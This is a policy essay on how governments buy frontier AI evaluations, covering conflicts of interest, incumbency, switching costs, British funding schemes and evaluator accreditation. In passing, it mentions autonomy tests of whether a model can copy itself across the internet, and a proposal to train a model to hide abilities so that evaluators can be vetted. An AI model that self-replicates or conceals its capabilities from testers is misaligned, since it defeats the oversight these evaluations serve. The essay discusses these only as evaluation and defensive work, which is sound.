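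Irregular hasn't suffered commercially. Nevo told Globes that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships had become stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote that they looked forward to continuing to work with it. Antena 3, citing CNBC, puts Irregular's 2025 valuation at $450 million. In September 2026, Globes reported that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, though the deal wasn't final.

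One explanation is that developers had no other supplier to turn to. Another is that they considered the mistake partly their own and easy to fix, and preferred a supplier that had just learned from it. Demand for cyber testing was also rising quickly, so investors might have paid more for any firm in the field. The valuation is consistent with all of these explanations. A better test would be whether the same developers have since hired a second cyber evaluator.

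### Three kinds of conflict of interest

American procurement rules cover contractors whose other business depends on the companies they evaluate. GAO, following a 1995 decision about military health contracts, sorts organizational conflicts of interest into three kinds: impaired objectivity, biased ground rules and unequal access to information. The rules would apply to Irregular only if it worked for an American agency, but they are a useful way to think about any evaluator that developers pay.

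**Impaired objectivity** means that a contractor's judgment for the government could affect its own interests. If NIST hired Irregular to test an OpenAI model, a severe finding might delay the release and annoy OpenAI, a paying customer. Irregular could soften its findings without falsifying anything, by stopping its search for attacks a day early or describing a borderline result as reassuring.

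Another difficulty is that Irregular now helps train models to make them safer, according to Nevo. If it tested a model it had helped train, it would be evaluating some of its own work. Ownership can also matter, because Thrive Capital, one of the two firms leading the new funding round, is a major investor in OpenAI. If the deal goes through, an OpenAI shareholder will own part of a company that tests OpenAI's models.

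Separating the staff who work for the government from those who work for developers doesn't solve this, because the company as a whole still gains or loses. GAO has regularly dismissed such internal barriers as irrelevant to impaired objectivity. An agency could instead give the affected work to a subcontractor without ties to the developer, or have its own staff run the test and score the answers.

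**Biased ground rules** arise when a firm working for the government helps write the requirements for a contract it might later want. Suppose an agency pays Irregular to advise it on cyber testing, and Irregular recommends a simulated network with the same features as its own platform. Other bidders would then have to copy the platform or lose. DSIT's 2024 contract with Pattern Labs covered both advice and evaluation, and an American agency buying both would have to consider this risk before its next tender.

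Irregular is also preparing a white paper on how to run cyber tests safely, and OpenAI plans to take part. The paper wouldn't normally create this kind of conflict, because nobody in government hired Irregular to write it. But if an agency copied it into a tender, that could have much the same effect. The agency would be wise to ask several other evaluators which parts are necessary for safety and which are just Irregular's way of working.

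The FAR has long barred a contractor that writes a statement of work from supplying the services, but one exception applies if the contractor is the sole source. An adviser that writes requirements only it can meet could qualify for this exception only if the agency showed that it needs what the adviser described.

**Unequal access to information** arises when one government contract gives a firm non-public information that could help it win another. An evaluator working for CAISI might see rivals' test methods, the government's future plans or the price of a competing bid. An internal barrier is a more sensible remedy here because it can keep the information from the people who write the next bid. The agency can also give the same information to every bidder, unless it is secret or belongs to someone else.

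Neither ordinary experience nor most of what Irregular learns from private customers counts as an unfair advantage. Its knowledge of several unreleased models may be the main reason to hire it. The more serious danger is that an evaluator that knows which test results would worry the government could help a developer train its model to do well on those tests. A contract would need to forbid this, and the developer would need to agree to let the evaluator keep secrets from it.

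### Exclusion, waivers and evaluators that refuse payment

An American contracting officer must look for significant conflicts of interest and avoid, neutralize or reduce them before making an award. If that isn't possible, a senior official can waive the rules in writing on the ground that applying them would not be in the government's interest. A rival has little chance of overturning a waiver at GAO, which normally checks only whether the agency followed the procedure.

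Suppose an agency wants a cyber test of an OpenAI model and knows four firms that could run it. OpenAI pays two of them for other tests, and an OpenAI investor owns part of a third. If the agency excludes all three, it has only one possible supplier. That supplier can charge more and may be busy, and the agency would have no other eligible firm to repeat the test. The agency would also have to explain in its sole-source justification why it needs this degree of independence, because it chose to exclude the others.

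If the agency waives the conflicts instead, it can hold a competition, but the winner's findings will be less credible, mostly when they are reassuring. A paid evaluator that reports a dangerous capability is acting against its commercial interest, so people have more reason to believe it. When the same evaluator finds nothing, a skeptical legislator can reasonably ask how thoroughly it tested.

An agency has options between excluding every firm that developers pay and waiving every conflict of interest. It could ask each bidder how much of its income comes from the developer in question and set a limit, since 2 percent is easier to accept than 60. It could also bar a firm only from testing the models of developers that pay it, though that rule would leave Irregular with few American frontier models to test. The rules could also be stricter for some jobs than for others. A firm that developers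 pay could write tasks for government staff to run, because other experts can inspect a task for bias. It is much harder to check afterwards whether a tester gave up too early when trying to draw out a model's full ability.

As of 2025, METR's policy was to accept no payment from developers for evaluating their models, and donors covered its costs. Its staff don't have to worry that they will lose a contract with the company they are testing if they write a harsh report. METR did accept free model access and computing credits, which are worth a good deal to an organization that runs AI agents for hours at a time. A developer can withdraw these, so refusing money reduces the pressure on an evaluator but doesn't remove it.

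Apollo Research, the other evaluator that Bhimireddy named, is a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit while pursuing a stated public purpose. A buyer can't tell from that legal form who pays for Apollo's work and would have to ask, as with any other company.

Refusing developers' money also limits how fast an evaluator can grow. Irregular raised $80 million from investors who expected developers to keep paying for tests. METR has to persuade donors, who may lose interest or have views of their own about AI. A government could pay an evaluator like METR directly, which would make it easier for the evaluator to keep refusing developers' money. But if the government accepted only evaluators that refuse it, it might find just one that could do a particular test, and developers would still decide whether to give that evaluator access to the model.

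## What studies of other government contracts show about incumbents

Irregular says its clients stayed after its faulty tests. A government may likewise rehire the incumbent, the supplier that holds or last held the contract, because it is still the best firm for the work, in which case it has earned its advantage. The government may instead be locked in, meaning that changing evaluators would cost so much that it would keep the incumbent even if a rival were somewhat better.

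### How a first award helps win the next

An evaluator that has worked for DSIT knows which capabilities worry its staff, how they like to see results and how long their approvals take. It can therefore write a better bid and waste less time once the contract starts. Most of this advantage is earned, because the knowledge improves the work, but a buyer could share much of it with every bidder in the tender documents.

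A first contract also gives an evaluator an earlier project to cite, which many tenders require. This record is a fair advantage if it shows that the work was good, but often it shows only that the work was done. American contracting officials seem to know this. *Winning by Default* (Kang and Miller, 2021), a study of federal technology contracts, cites a 2009 GAO report that found officials reluctant to rely more on past performance. They doubted that the records were reliable and found it hard to judge whether past work was relevant to a new contract.

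Other advantages come closer to lock-in. The incumbent's software may already be connected to the government's computers, and the government may want new scores that it can compare with earlier ones. The contract also helped pay for the incumbent's team, which may be very good. If the government next asks for a team that can start immediately, the incumbent has one, while a rival would still have to hire.

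Contracts can also grow while a supplier is in place, as Pattern Labs' did by half within about two months.

One way to separate the two kinds of advantage is to ask whether the incumbent would still win if every bidder had the same software, baselines and information about the buyer. Award notices rarely show the answer, but economists have tried to answer similar questions for other kinds of contract, where they can compare thousands of awards.

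### Why American agencies get so few bids

In fiscal year 2015, 44 percent of federal procurement money went to contracts that had drawn a single bid. Kang and Miller studied why, using a main sample of 6,981 information technology and telecommunications contracts signed between fiscal years 2004 and 2015. The average final price was about $364,000, close to the size of DSIT's direct awards of early 2024. Agencies had invited competing bids for about a third of the contracts.

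Among a larger group of 17,123 contracts, agencies chose to award 6,183 without competition. The main reason they recorded was a patent, copyright or brand, which accounted for 64 percent of these cases. Only 6 percent were follow-on contracts and 5 percent were urgent. In some written justifications, agencies acknowledged that other companies sold similar products. In one from 2012, the buyer wrote that several vendors offered comparable medical imaging software but only one brand had the server technology it needed. An agency could make a similar argument about an evaluator's private task suite.

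Kang and Miller then modeled the agency's decision. In the model, some sellers can do a job more cheaply than others, the agency doesn't know which ones, and finding each additional bidder costs money. They estimated that 94 percent of sellers were the cheaper type, so an agency that dealt with one seller ran little risk of overpaying. Removing that risk completely would have saved the agency about $4,500 per contract on average, while finding one more bidder cost about $1,700.

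They also simulated a rule that would force agencies to compete every contract and search hard enough to expect at least two bids. In the simulation, payments to contractors fell by $950 per contract but the agencies' search costs rose by $1,340, so the rule cost more than it saved.

There was little sign of favoritism. The model counts any attachment to a default seller as part of the cost of inviting bids, which averaged about $60. Agencies that had bought something similar in the previous three years were no less likely to hold a competition. But most sellers in the data won only one contract, so few had much of a relationship with the buyer to exploit.

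The result depends heavily on the sellers being alike. When Kang and Miller reduced the share of cheaper sellers to half, the expected number of bids rose from 1.6 to about 6.5, because searching for more bidders became worthwhile. Evaluators probably differ from one another much more than sellers of computers and network equipment. A government that hires a general consultancy when it needs virologists may lose far more than $4,500. Even within this sample, competition was worth about $6,600 more per contract for services than for products, although finding another bidder for a service was also more expensive.

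A low bid count can also reflect how busy the buyer is. Agencies whose contracting officers had heavier workloads received about 0.27 fewer bids per contract, compared with an average of 1.64.

### Advertising small defense contracts

American agencies must normally advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to exceed $25,000. Below that, they can approach firms they know. A contract for $26,000 is otherwise much like one for $24,000, so a sudden change in results at the threshold is probably due to the advertising. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) uses this rule to study about 86,000 Defense Department contracts from fiscal years 2015 to 2019, each worth between $10,000 and $40,000.

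Advertising added about 2.3 bids to an average of 3.5 per contract and cut prices by about 6 percent. Just above the threshold, the winner was also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to be a new firm, even though the rule raised the share of contracts advertised only from about 30 to 50 percent.

The outsiders did worse once they had the work. Advertised contracts were 7.6 percentage points more likely to run over budget and about 5 points more likely to finish late, though the estimate for delays is less certain. When Carril and colleagues compared contracts won by the same firm, both differences shrank and were statistically indistinguishable from zero. So a given firm performed about as well whether or not the buyer had advertised, and the worse results came from the different firms that advertising attracted.

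Nearly all the harm from advertising contracts was in the most complex quarter of purchases. Advertising also cut prices most for those contracts, by 9.6 percent compared with 4 percent for the simplest quarter, so it offered a lower initial price at the risk of a later overrun. In a simulation, the Defense Department saved about 1.5 percent by advertising almost all its simple purchases and few of its most complex ones.

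This finding is the hardest to square with putting every evaluation contract out to open tender, since evaluation is surely complex work. But the defense buyers had to take the lowest acceptable price, whereas DSIT gave quality 70 percent of the score in its 2025 cyber and autonomy competition and so had a much better chance of rejecting a cheap, weak bidder. Carril and colleagues also left out research contracts, and the largest contract in their study would barely pay for one set of human baselines.

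Carril and colleagues' estimates of what buyers want bear more directly on incumbents. Buyers preferred the firms they would have told about the contract anyway, and did so more than those firms' prices and expected overruns could explain. A buyer would pay about 4.6 percent more, or about $1,150 on a $25,000 contract, for a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that one of these firms won. Carril and colleagues don't try to say whether the reason is convenience, habit or corruption. It could also be good work that doesn't show up in budgets and delivery dates, in which case some of the preference would be earned.

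Kang and Miller's $60 is much smaller than that. This may partly be because their buyers dealt with the same market less often. For this part of their study, Carril and colleagues used only products that an office had bought at least four times, while most of Kang and Miller's agencies had not recently made a similar purchase. A government that tests every important new model is more like the repeat buyers, so it has more opportunity to become attached to a supplier.

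Wider competition can also discourage firms the buyer already knows from bidding. These firms were less likely to bid when they expected more rivals, although the newcomers' bids still lowered the price overall. A small evaluator with plenty of other work might also decide not to bid, and the government could then receive more bids but none from the evaluator it most wanted.

### Choosing whom to invite in Italy

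Italian rules once required an open auction for public works above a certain value. Below that threshold, buyers could more easily limit the auction to firms they chose to invite. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared works above and below the threshold. Where buyers had more discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly, but the results were no worse and may have been better. This held when they accounted for corruption and court efficiency in each region.

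According to their VoxEU column, fewer firms bid when there was discretion, larger ones tended to win, and the works took less time overall. The winner's discount and cost overruns did not change. Repeat winners delivered faster than comparable firms, which suggests that at least some of them deserved to win again. However, the comparison can only account for differences that appear in the records, so the repeat winners may have been getting easier jobs.

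The Italian buyers could choose which firms to invite, but those firms still had to bid against one another in an auction. The study is therefore good evidence for inviting three or four known evaluators to compete, but much weaker evidence for awarding one of them the contract without competition.

Restricting the field left prices unchanged in the Italian study, but American buyers who did not advertise paid about 6 percent more. Another Italian study, by Coviello and Mariniello (2014), differs from both, finding that publicity lowered prices without causing delays. Carril and colleagues point out that the auctions in that study usually excluded the lowest bids, so a reckless bidder was less likely to win. Those auctions also had 36 bidders on average, and publicity added only about three. Adding two bidders to a field of three or four, as in the American contracts, changes the competition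 much more. Britain's competitions for chemistry and biology work drew two to four bids, so the American figures are probably the better guide there. The 18 bids DSIT received for cyber and autonomy work fall between the American and Italian field sizes.

Bargaining may explain why Kang and Miller found little to gain from competition while Carril and colleagues found real savings. The agencies Kang and Miller studied negotiated, and in their model a skilled negotiator can get most of the benefit of a second bid without having one. The buyers Carril and colleagues studied took the lowest offer. An agency with its own testers, like Britain's institute or CAISI, can tell whether an evaluator is asking too much for a month's work, while an agency without them would depend more on a rival's bid.

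### What delivery dates and budgets miss

All of these studies measure a supplier's performance mainly by price, cost overruns and delays. Those measures are sensible for a roof repair because the buyer can also inspect the roof. An evaluation can be delivered on time and on budget and still miss a dangerous capability, and the buyer may learn of the mistake only from a second evaluator or an accident. The price and delivery date of Irregular's faulty tests, for example, would not have revealed the open internet connection.

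Finishing on time and within budget doesn't necessarily mean an evaluator did good work, which weakens the case both for and against incumbents. Italy's repeat winners finished sooner, but an evaluator can finish sooner by giving up early on a difficult attack. America's newcomers ran over budget more often, but an evaluator might ask for more money to spend another two weeks on something worrying it has found. A government could learn more by counting how many known weaknesses each team finds in the same practice model than by comparing how often they meet deadlines.

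The studies also treat each contract as a purchase of one thing. A second computer network is a waste once an agency has one that works, but a second evaluation on different tasks is useful even when the first was good. Agreement between the two teams makes a finding more credible, and the government can investigate where they disagree. Kang and Miller's figure of a few thousand dollars per contract is therefore little help in estimating what a second qualified evaluator is worth.

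### An invented switching cost

The organizations and figures in this example are invented. An agency pays Hazel, an evaluator, $300,000 per test to run 100 private autonomy tasks on a new model. The contract is ending, and the agency wants four more tests. Rowan, a rival, has 100 tasks of its own but no human baselines for them.

Rowan would need three professionals to attempt each task. If an attempt takes four hours and costs $150 an hour, the baselines come to $180,000. The agency also wants to compare new scores with old ones, so Rowan would have to run its tasks on a model that Hazel has already tested. That would cost another $60,000. Changing evaluators would therefore cost $240,000 before Rowan tests anything new.

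| Tests in the next contract | Switching cost per test | Price at which Rowan matches Hazel | Discount Rowan must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $120,000 | $180,000 | 40% |
| 4 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |
| 8 | $30,000 | $270,000 | 10% |

On a four-test contract, Rowan has to charge 20 percent less than Hazel to cost the agency the same. If Rowan also charges $300,000 a test, Hazel could raise its price to almost $360,000 and still cost the agency less. A longer contract makes it easier for Rowan to win, but it also makes the agency wait longer before anyone can challenge the winner.

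Rowan could instead offer better work at the same price. Suppose the agency uses DSIT's 2025 weights and counts the switching cost as part of Rowan's bid. Hazel's total is then $1.2 million and Rowan's is $1.44 million. Under the common price formula, Hazel gets all 20 points for price and Rowan gets 16.7. Rowan can make up the difference with about three and a half more points for quality. An incumbent with a strong price advantage can therefore still be vulnerable when the buyer cares mostly about quality and can judge it.

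Progress in AI also reduces Hazel's advantage. If new models can already solve half of Hazel's tasks, Hazel has to replace those 50 and pay for new baselines, which would cost $90,000 at the same rates. Rowan's disadvantage then falls to $150,000, and the discount it needs over four tests falls from 20 to 12.5 percent.

The agency might also keep Hazel for all four tests and hire Rowan to repeat one of them. That would add $540,000, with $240,000 for the switching cost and $300,000 for the test. It is a lot of money for one more score, but Rowan would have its baselines ready for the next competition, and the agency would learn whether Hazel's were sound. If Hazel's professionals had needed six hours for the kind of job that Rowan's finished in two, a model that seemed to outperform professionals in general might have been faster or better only than the ones Hazel hired.

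## Ways to widen the pool of qualified evaluators

Hiring Rowan to repeat one of Hazel's tests would give the invented agency both a second score and a second qualified evaluator. A government can also fund new suppliers before it has a particular test to buy, or remove the obstacles that keep capable firms out. Britain has spent several million pounds funding new suppliers but has published very little about the results.

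### Paying firms to enter the market

In October 2024 DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small London company, to run the Evaluation Sourcing Fund, a £2.3 million fund for buying evaluations from outsiders. It lasted a little over five months. The UK AI Security Institute wanted the outside work "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", according to DSIT (2025). DSIT chose Smarter Society 12 days after the deadline for bids, whereas its open chemistry and biology tender took about five months from the deadline to a signed contract.

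DSIT published the award notice in October 2025, more than six months after the fund closed, so evaluators could not have learned of the fund from it in time to apply. The notice doesn't name any evaluator that received money or give the number of evaluations, and no other account of the results has been found.

A bounty that the UK AI Security Institute ran the same winter gives a better idea of what such a fund could buy. It launched on November 5, two weeks after Smarter Society's contract began, and finished work was due by March 15, two weeks before that contract ended. The dates are consistent with a link between the bounty and the fund, but no published document connects the two.

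The institute (AISI) invited individuals and organizations to design tests of autonomy, such as whether a model can copy itself across the internet. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds, the software that gives an agent its tools and prompts. Applicants first sent in a design. If the technical staff liked a design for a test, the applicant received £2,000 for computing and built the test with the institute's feedback. If the test met the criteria, the applicant earned £100 to £200 per hour of development, or roughly £3,000 to £15,000 per test. Before any fee for running the fund, £2.3 million would have paid for about 135 tests at £15,000 each plus the computing money, compared with the 189 tests in METR's HCAST suite.

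The institute extended the first deadline by two weeks because of "higher-than-expected interest", so a fair number of people evidently thought they could write such tests. It hasn't published how many people applied or how many tests it accepted.

A bounty buys a test, but the person who wrote it may have no secure computers and no experience with an unreleased model. The entrant also carries most of the risk. Someone who spends 100 hours on a test that the institute rejects keeps only the computing money. A student might accept that, but a company with salaries to pay probably wouldn't. Still, a bounty is a cheap way for a buyer and a newcomer to find out whether they can work together, and the winner can cite the project in later tenders.

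DSIT's second contract of that winter went to Capgemini, a large consultancy, for £1.875 million. DSIT wanted a "Strategic Business Partner" to help the institute "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace" (DSIT, 2025). The job included advice and AI market research, as part of a plan to contract a series of partners to develop evaluations. It ran from December 19, 2024, to March 31, 2025, at about £18,000 per calendar day. Some of that money may have been for the partners, but DSIT gave only the total.

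DSIT hasn't published which partners Capgemini found, if any. The best evidence that the spending helped is that DSIT received 18 bids for the cyber and autonomy contract it signed three months after both market contracts ended. But a £5 million contract would have attracted bidders anyway, and the field was growing. DSIT could settle the question quickly by checking how many of the 18 bidders had entered the bounty, received money from the fund or heard from Capgemini.

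The institute kept paying established specialists in the meantime. DSIT's spending records for March 2025 include £260,100 to Pattern Labs, a year after that firm's direct award, and £702,730 to Gray Swan, an American AI security company. The Gray Swan payment would have covered about 41 bounty tests at the top rate.

DSIT made those payments on the last two days of the British government's financial year, and the fund and the Capgemini contract both ended on the last day. The end of the financial year seems to have set the timetable for much of this spending. A firm can write a few tests in five months, but it would be rash to hire a permanent team for a scheme that short.

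Later schemes gave people more time. AISI's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, according to DSIT (2025). AISI meant it partly to "bridge the gap between AISI and academia", where many of the scarce virologists work, and promised a first answer within 12 weeks. A grant suits a university that wants to develop a new method, but it normally supports the researcher's own project, so it doesn't give the government a team to call on when it has a model to evaluate.

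The National Physical Laboratory's Centre for AI Measurement, itself the subject of a direct award, has the longest run.

| British scheme | Period | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Sourcing Fund, run by Smarter Society | October 2024 to March 2025 | £2.3 million |
| Bounty for autonomy tests | November 2024 to March 2025 | About £3,000 to £15,000 per successful test, plus £2,000 for computing |
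| Market partner, Capgemini | December 2024 to March 2025 | £1.875 million |
| Challenge Fund | Open to applications March to August 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 per grant |
| Centre for AI Measurement | April 2026 to March 2030 | £10.5 million |

The Centre is part of a wider plan to build a British industry in AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as they should. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) calls it a central pillar of the government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund. NPL wants to help people develop and pilot assurance tools and get them to market faster. In March 2026 a minister described the Centre as one of the steps the government had taken to build the industry (Lloyd, 2026, *New Businesses*). It is too early to judge the results, since NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gives November 10 as the date of the opening event,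 seven months after the contract's start date.

Most assurance work is very different from testing frontier models. A company that is good at checking a bank's lending software for bias may know nothing about viruses. But DSIT asked the Centre to concentrate its research on highly capable systems, and good measurement methods would help any newcomer. If the Centre publishes a sound way to decide how many times to repeat a test, or how much two graders may disagree, a small evaluator won't have to invent one and persuade a buyer to trust it.

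### Sharing the fixed costs

The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and several companion tools, including ones for isolating agents and building cyber tests. Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, claims in *Our 2025 year in review* that these tools make good evaluation easier. His claim isn't independent, but a newcomer plainly saves months by not having to build a platform.

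A shared format also makes it easier to replace a supplier. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) required outsiders to build every test for the institute's autonomy suite in Inspect. If the invented evaluator Alder had built its sabotage tests that way and been willing to lend them, its rival Cedar could have learned much faster how to run them.

Free software still needs paid staff to maintain it. Inspect Evals is a public library of more than 90 ready-made tests, used by CAISI, METR and RAND. *Inspect Evals*, a donation appeal from Arcadia Impact, the British organization that maintains the library, details the costs. Under contracts with the institute that began in January 2025, Arcadia Impact had done about £110,000 of work by that September. It then asked for its staff to grow from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3. Instead, the staff shrank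 to 1.2, because the institute's budget was tight and a new requirement to include value-added tax used up part of it. Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to cover the next three months.

With donors' money, Arcadia Impact expected to have about £90,000 for those three months, enough for three full-time people. A year at that level would cost about £360,000, less than a fifth of what DSIT agreed to pay Capgemini for three and a half months. It is odd that the institute could afford a consultancy to stimulate the market but left private donors to pay for the upkeep of a library that much of the market uses.

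The library had quality problems too. Staff at the British and American institutes told Arcadia Impact that they didn't fully trust the tests and ran their own checks before using them. Some tests crashed. Others failed silently. For example, a badly set up tool could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. A fault in a shared library can mislead everyone who uses it, much as Irregular's open connection affected four developers. But anyone can inspect open code, and outside contributors do find and fix mistakes, so the quality problems are a good reason to fund the library's upkeep rather than have each evaluator write everything privately.

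Open tools save a newcomer the cost of the platform, but it still has to pay for a private task bank.

Computing is easier to subsidize. The institute's £2,000 payments are a small example. It has also released optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. If a model passes an easy task 50 times in a row, the evaluator can spend its remaining money on tasks the model sometimes fails. These savings matter more to an evaluator that pays for every run than to a developer.

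A secure place to work costs far more, and after the summer of 2026 buyers will examine it more closely. The UK AI Security Institute published an update on October 1 on the security changes it had made to its frontier tests and the work that remained. If contractors could run their tests in the institute's environment, a small cyber firm could compete without building its own, but everyone would then depend on the same controls. When the institute stopped a set of its cyber tests in July, any contractors sharing its facility might have had to stop too. A government that shares its facility would therefore want at least one outside team that can work elsewhere. Biology questions need less of this protection, because a model that only answers questions can't attack another computer.

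Security clearances are harder to arrange in advance. An American agency generally can't sponsor a company for one unless it expects to give the company classified work, so it can't clear every promising newcomer. But it can start the paperwork when it signs a general agreement with several firms, as NIST did with five for chemistry and biology, if it expects some of the orders to be classified. Waiting until an order is ready would favor firms that already had clearances.

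### Buying the parts separately

A specialist can compete more easily if the buyer awards separate contracts for writing tasks, setting human baselines and running the tests. The EU divides its lots by risk, and a buyer can also divide the work by skill. DSIT has done this with participant recruitment for studies. Find Tender's *AI Security Institute* records an August 2025 contract for this work, which drew two bids, one from a small or medium-sized firm. A company that is good at finding and paying participants can do this job without knowing anything about frontier models.

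The same approach would work for human baselines. The buyer could give a recruitment firm 50 cyber tasks and ask it to find 150 professionals, time them on the tasks and keep full records. If the buyer owns the records, the next evaluator can use them, which removes the largest part of the switching cost in the example of Hazel and Rowan.

When several suppliers share the work, someone has to fit the parts together, and mistakes happen where one supplier's job ends and another's begins. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, each thought a test environment was closed, and neither checked. Adding a third supplier would create more such gaps. The institute and CAISI have their own testers, who can keep the list of checks and refuse to start until someone has signed each one. A government without such a team is probably better off paying a lead contractor to do this, even though fewer firms could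 then bid.

### Opening access to the models

A newcomer may have tasks, experts and a secure room and still be unable to test an unreleased model because the developer won't give it access. Beaumont reports that British government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, include commitments to work with the institute, and that a partnership with Google DeepMind provides for shared data access. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research with the British institute on evaluating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Commitments to work with the institute are useful, but they don't oblige a developer to accept whichever firm the institute hires.

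When a government next renews its agreement with a developer, it could ask for a clause requiring the developer to give the same access to any evaluator the government appoints, provided the evaluator meets security conditions set in advance. The clause might also give the developer five working days to object and require a reason for any objection. The government would have to secure the clause before advertising a contract, so that every bidder could count on access.

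Negotiating access for more evaluators costs little apart from lawyers' time, but developers can refuse because the British and American agreements are voluntary. They also have a serious reason to limit who handles a model with its safeguards reduced, since each extra evaluator is another place from which the model, or a list of its most dangerous abilities, could leak. The government can reduce that risk by keeping the model on the developer's computers or in secure government rooms, and letting evaluators send in tests and receive scores. It can hold a competition if a developer accepts even two evaluators instead of one.

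Researchers can lose access even to models that are already public. Developers' terms of use usually forbid trying to make a model misbehave, and a developer can close the account of a researcher who does so. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed two protections, called safe harbors. Under the legal safe harbor, developers would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Under the technical one, developers would not suspend those people's accounts, and an independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies.

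Someone with bad intentions could claim these protections by posing as a researcher. An independent check on applicants before they start would address much of this concern, though it would also add another wait. The protections wouldn't give anyone access to a model before its release, but they could still help indirectly. A group that has spent a year finding real weaknesses in public models has a track record to show a government, and a developer has less reason to call it unknown.

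### Registers, standards and accreditation

An official who can't judge a virology test is likely to hire a firm whose name they recognize. A public list of competent evaluators would give them more firms to consider, but its effect on competition depends on what a firm has to do to get listed.

Two recent California measures take different approaches. Under AB 1405, people who audit AI systems enroll with a state agency and appear on a public list. Newcomers can enroll easily, but buyers learn little about quality from the list. SB 813 is more selective, with the state approving private bodies to verify the safety of AI. Buyers learn more from approval, but whoever sets the conditions for it decides how many competitors there will be.

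The American government keeps a selective list of assessors for FedRAMP, its program for approving cloud services. A cloud company hires an assessor from the list to check its security, and the government uses the assessor's report to decide whether agencies may use the service. FedRAMP named its first nine assessors in 2012, and the list later grew to about 40. An accreditation body checks each candidate against an international standard for inspection bodies and some additional FedRAMP requirements.

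The list could grow because the assessors check a published set of security controls. A small company can study the controls, hire people who have worked with them and apply for accreditation. Once accredited, it gives cloud companies a reason to consider a firm they had never heard of. Frontier evaluation has no such set of controls. If a government began accrediting evaluators now, it would have to judge them mainly by their experience, and the firms with experience are the ones that developers and governments have already chosen. A rule requiring three completed tests of unreleased models, for example, would exclude nearly everyone except a handful of incumbents.

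Accreditation also takes time. In July 2024 BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing, reported that the country's accreditation service was working on AI management systems, the processes an organization uses to run its AI work. In January 2026 it reported the service's first accreditation for certifying AI, which went to BSI, the national standards body. BSI was already very well established, and a good frontier test may not stay useful for the eighteen months between the two reports.

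An accreditation fee matters more to small firms. If accreditation cost £50,000, the fee would be 1 percent of DSIT's £5 million cyber and autonomy contract but nearly 80 percent of SaferAI's £63,543 award. A firm that expected to win only small contracts would not seek accreditation, and the buyer might conclude that few firms were competent.

In Britain, an AI Assurance Consortium launched in 2026 with DSIT's support has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that different assurance jobs need, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Describing skills job by job could help newcomers, because a chemist could show they are fit to grade answers without also knowing how to run an AI agent. But the people writing the framework come largely from older professions. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust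 in AI*, the head of the Chartered Quality Institute, a founding member, asks for assurance to rest on established principles of quality management. Those principles are useful for checking that a firm keeps proper records, but not for testing whether its staff can draw out a model's capabilities.

Evaluators could write the standard themselves, as the AI Evaluator Forum set out to do. They know the work best, but they would also gain a lot from a standard that resembles their own methods. For example, a requirement that "the evaluator shall use tasks calibrated against human professionals" would reasonably describe METR's practice but might exclude a team with a cheaper method that works. A standard is less likely to exclude such teams if it specifies what a result must show and lets evaluators choose the method.

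A government could also test evaluators directly. It could take an open-weight model, train it to hide a few abilities, and give every applicant the same two weeks to find them. A firm founded six months ago would have the same chance as METR, and the government would not need any developer's permission. It would have to make a new model for each round because teams talk to one another. A team that finds planted abilities might still miss natural ones, but the test would be much better evidence than a list of past clients. Firms that passed in biology could go on the list for biology only, and the list could take applications all year, as the British purchasing system for AI does and NIST's CAPSS vehicle does not.

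### Terms for a sole-source award

Sometimes only one evaluator can do a test, whatever the buyer did beforehand. The buyer can still write the contract so that it is harder to claim next time that only one evaluator can do the work.

When only one supplier can do the work, a buyer can limit the length of the contract, much as American law already limits most urgent awards to a year. But very short contracts make staffing hard to plan, as Arcadia Impact found when it had to plan three months at a time. A one-year contract for a named series of tests, with no option to extend, would let the supplier keep its team and still give rivals a date to prepare for.

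**A trial task for a second supplier.** The buyer sets aside a small part of the budget for another firm. Ten percent of Pattern Labs' final price in 2024 would have been about £29,000, enough to pay for one test at the top of the later bounty's range, with computing, or five at the bottom. The trial wouldn't have made the second firm ready to take over, but the institute would have seen its work, and the next official to write that only one firm could supply cyber evaluation would have had to address that evidence. The usual objection is that staff who are short of time must manage two suppliers. For a single urgent test, that is a fair reason to delay the trial until the test is over.

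**Handover duties.** The buyer should agree on these before it signs, while the supplier still wants the contract. They would normally cover:

- the tasks and marking schemes, in a common format such as Inspect's
- the full records behind any human baselines, including failed attempts
- the settings and software versions used for each run
- a license that lets the buyer's next contractor run the tasks for the government
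- a few weeks of paid help for that contractor

An evaluator may refuse to license its best tasks, or charge much more for them, because its private task bank is most of what it has to sell and a rival that could study the tasks might copy them. To reduce that risk, the license can forbid any use outside the government contract, and the rival can run the tasks on government computers without taking a copy. If the evaluator still refuses, the buyer at least knows what staying with it will cost, and can pay someone else to write new tasks during the year.

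**Agencies could set dates for opening the next contract to competition.** In the United States, a sole-source justification must already list any steps the agency may take to remove barriers to competition before it buys again. "The agency will monitor the market" would probably meet that requirement without committing the agency to anything. A dated commitment, such as "The agency will publish a draft requirement by March 1 and invite bids by June 1," would give rivals time to find partners and hire. In Britain, public bodies that spend more than £100 million a year must publish notices of planned contracts worth more than £2 million. Most evaluation contracts are well below that threshold, but DSIT could announce its own voluntarily.

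### More work for the same people

AI developers will soon need more outside evaluators, and governments will want many of the same people. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028.

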